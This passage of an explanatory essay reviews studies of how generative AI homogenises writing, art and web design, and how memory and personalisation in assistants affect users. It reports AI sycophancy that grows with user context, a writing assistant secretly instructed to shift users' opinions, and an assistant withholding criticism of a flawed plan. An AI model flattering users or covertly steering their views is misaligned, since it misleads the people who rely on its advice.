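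Ideas stayed more diverse when the system let people develop them with the model in smaller steps and drew on a mixture of models and personas. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story plots from ten AI personas, and it too suggests that the loss of diversity depends partly on how a product generates its suggestions.

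The formula assumes that people who don't use the model keep working as before, but they may imitate AI-assisted work they read or deliberately avoid resembling it. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) argues that competition will limit homogenisation in markets that reward novelty. The table shows why this could happen. When 90% of people use the model, a user's work differs from other people's by 0.55 on average, while a non-user's still differs by 1.

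Competition may not limit use enough, though. Suppose the model's help is worth 0.1 to each user, and people also value being different, at 0.4 times their average difference from others. Once half of them use the model, each user gains 0.1 from its help and loses 0.1 in distinctiveness, so nobody else has a reason to start. The average person is then no better off than if the model did not exist. Average welfare would be highest if only a quarter used it, but at that point others would still gain by starting, because part of the distinctiveness lost with each new user is lost by existing users.

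### Published writing, art and websites

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who can use AI, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves, and much else changes at the same time.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much writing complexity varied each month across 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science papers. The variation trended downwards in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the computer science papers had been growing more uniform since at least 2018, so for them the release can explain only why the decline sped up.

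Sourati and colleagues also used detection software to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts, and tested whether that share helped predict later changes in variation. It did for Reddit and the scientific papers but not for the news articles. Such a test can't establish a cause, since something else could drive both trends. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the test fits about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data.

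A controlled test makes a causal effect more plausible. When GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished human-written texts, variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed largely the same. These models are old, and the complexity measure captures style rather than ideas.

*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on a Nature feature, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their articles became more alike in content and style. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compared junior researchers who revised their texts with GPT to those who didn't, and found that only the GPT users' style moved towards that of senior researchers. This comparison is better evidence of GPT's effect than a trend over time, although the researchers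 who chose to use GPT may have differed from the others in other ways. The convergence may also have helped the GPT users, if reviewers had previously marked them down for inexperienced writing.

In art, the effect of image generators on novelty depends on whether one looks at the average picture or the total. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarises two studies of an online art platform. In one, artists who adopted image generators produced more novel work that was worth more, but the average novelty of content across the platform fell. In the other, AI-assisted creators contributed more novel work in total because they produced more pictures, even though the average picture was less novel.

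*Patterns of Creativity* (2024) suggests that users of image generators also contribute to the sameness of the pictures by writing prompts with similar topics and wording. Even a model that responded perfectly to every prompt would produce similar pictures if everyone asked for the same thing.

The effect on websites is harder still to isolate, because layouts were becoming more alike long before generative AI. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and Gao (2026) call this effect unclear. They are concerned about "vibe coding", in which people describe the look and function they want instead of writing code. They argue that products designed to be effortless make homogenisation worse, and suggest adding "productive friction" that leads people to question the default. This seems sensible, but in *Who Thinks First?*, essays written with a chatbot that people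 had to unlock by engaging with the task were no more varied (0.187) than those written with an ordinary chatbot (0.188).

### When assistants remember their users

OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT in 2023 and a memory feature in 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since added similar features to Claude and Gemini. These features can make answers fit the user better, but they also give a model more opportunity to produce answers the user wants to hear.

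Jain and Park (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of interactions from 38 people. They distinguish agreement sycophancy, a tendency to be overly affirmative, from perspective sycophancy, the extent to which a model reflects the user's viewpoint. Profiles like those that memory features create increased agreement sycophancy the most, with a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even with synthetic context that did not come from the user, so part of the effect seems to come from having a longer context rather than from knowing the person. Models reflected users' viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately.

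Sycophancy can look like successful personalisation. Suppose a buyer thinks a flat is overpriced and its seller thinks it is cheap. If a model tells each of them they are right, its answers differ greatly and both users may be pleased, but at least one has received bad advice. Measuring how much answers differ between users, or how satisfied users are, would not reveal this problem, so someone also has to check whether the advice is sound.

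Agreement could also reinforce people's existing opinions. In an experiment that 刘 describes, a writing assistant secretly instructed to favour or oppose social media influenced what people wrote, and still influenced their opinions weeks later. The assistant pushed everyone in a group in the same direction, but a personalised one might push each user further in the direction they already leaned. The experiment did not test this.

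Personalisation also reduces users' privacy, because the model needs information about them. The JARVIS-Bench results suggest that even a month of detailed records reveals only some of a person's preferences, so many people might reasonably decide that the benefit is too small to justify sharing so much information.

A uniform style can, however, protect privacy. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), summarizing work by Sourati and colleagues, reports that software was on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics after language models had rewritten their texts. The researchers worry that psychologists and doctors could lose useful clues. But a job applicant may be glad if an employer can't infer their personality from a cover letter. An assistant that learned to write exactly like the applicant would restore those clues.

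### How far personalisation should go

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the PRISM study of raters, and three co-authors proposed in 2024 that personalisation should have limits at three levels. Governments would rule out some outputs for everyone. Companies could add restrictions or requirements for their own products, and users could adjust everything else. The researchers accept that personalisation can give people more control and serve groups that a single default neglects, but they also want to limit risks such as polarisation, profiling and loss of privacy.

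One reply to such limits is that uniform defaults also impose values. The models tested for Community Alignment, for example, leaned towards secular and self-expression values. 刘 also describes a study in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Their writing became more alike within each country, and the Indians' wording became more like the Americans'. The AI also tended to describe Indian festivals such as Diwali in generic terms. Refusing to personalise would leave these defaults in place, even though they suit some users much better than others.

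This is a good argument against a single default, but not against limits. A company can let users choose a religious or secular perspective, or Indian or American English, and still prevent the assistant from confirming false claims. It is harder to decide what to do when a preference conflicts with the user's own goal. For example, someone might clearly tell an assistant never to criticise their business plan, but if the plan has a serious flaw and the assistant follows that instruction, the business could fail.
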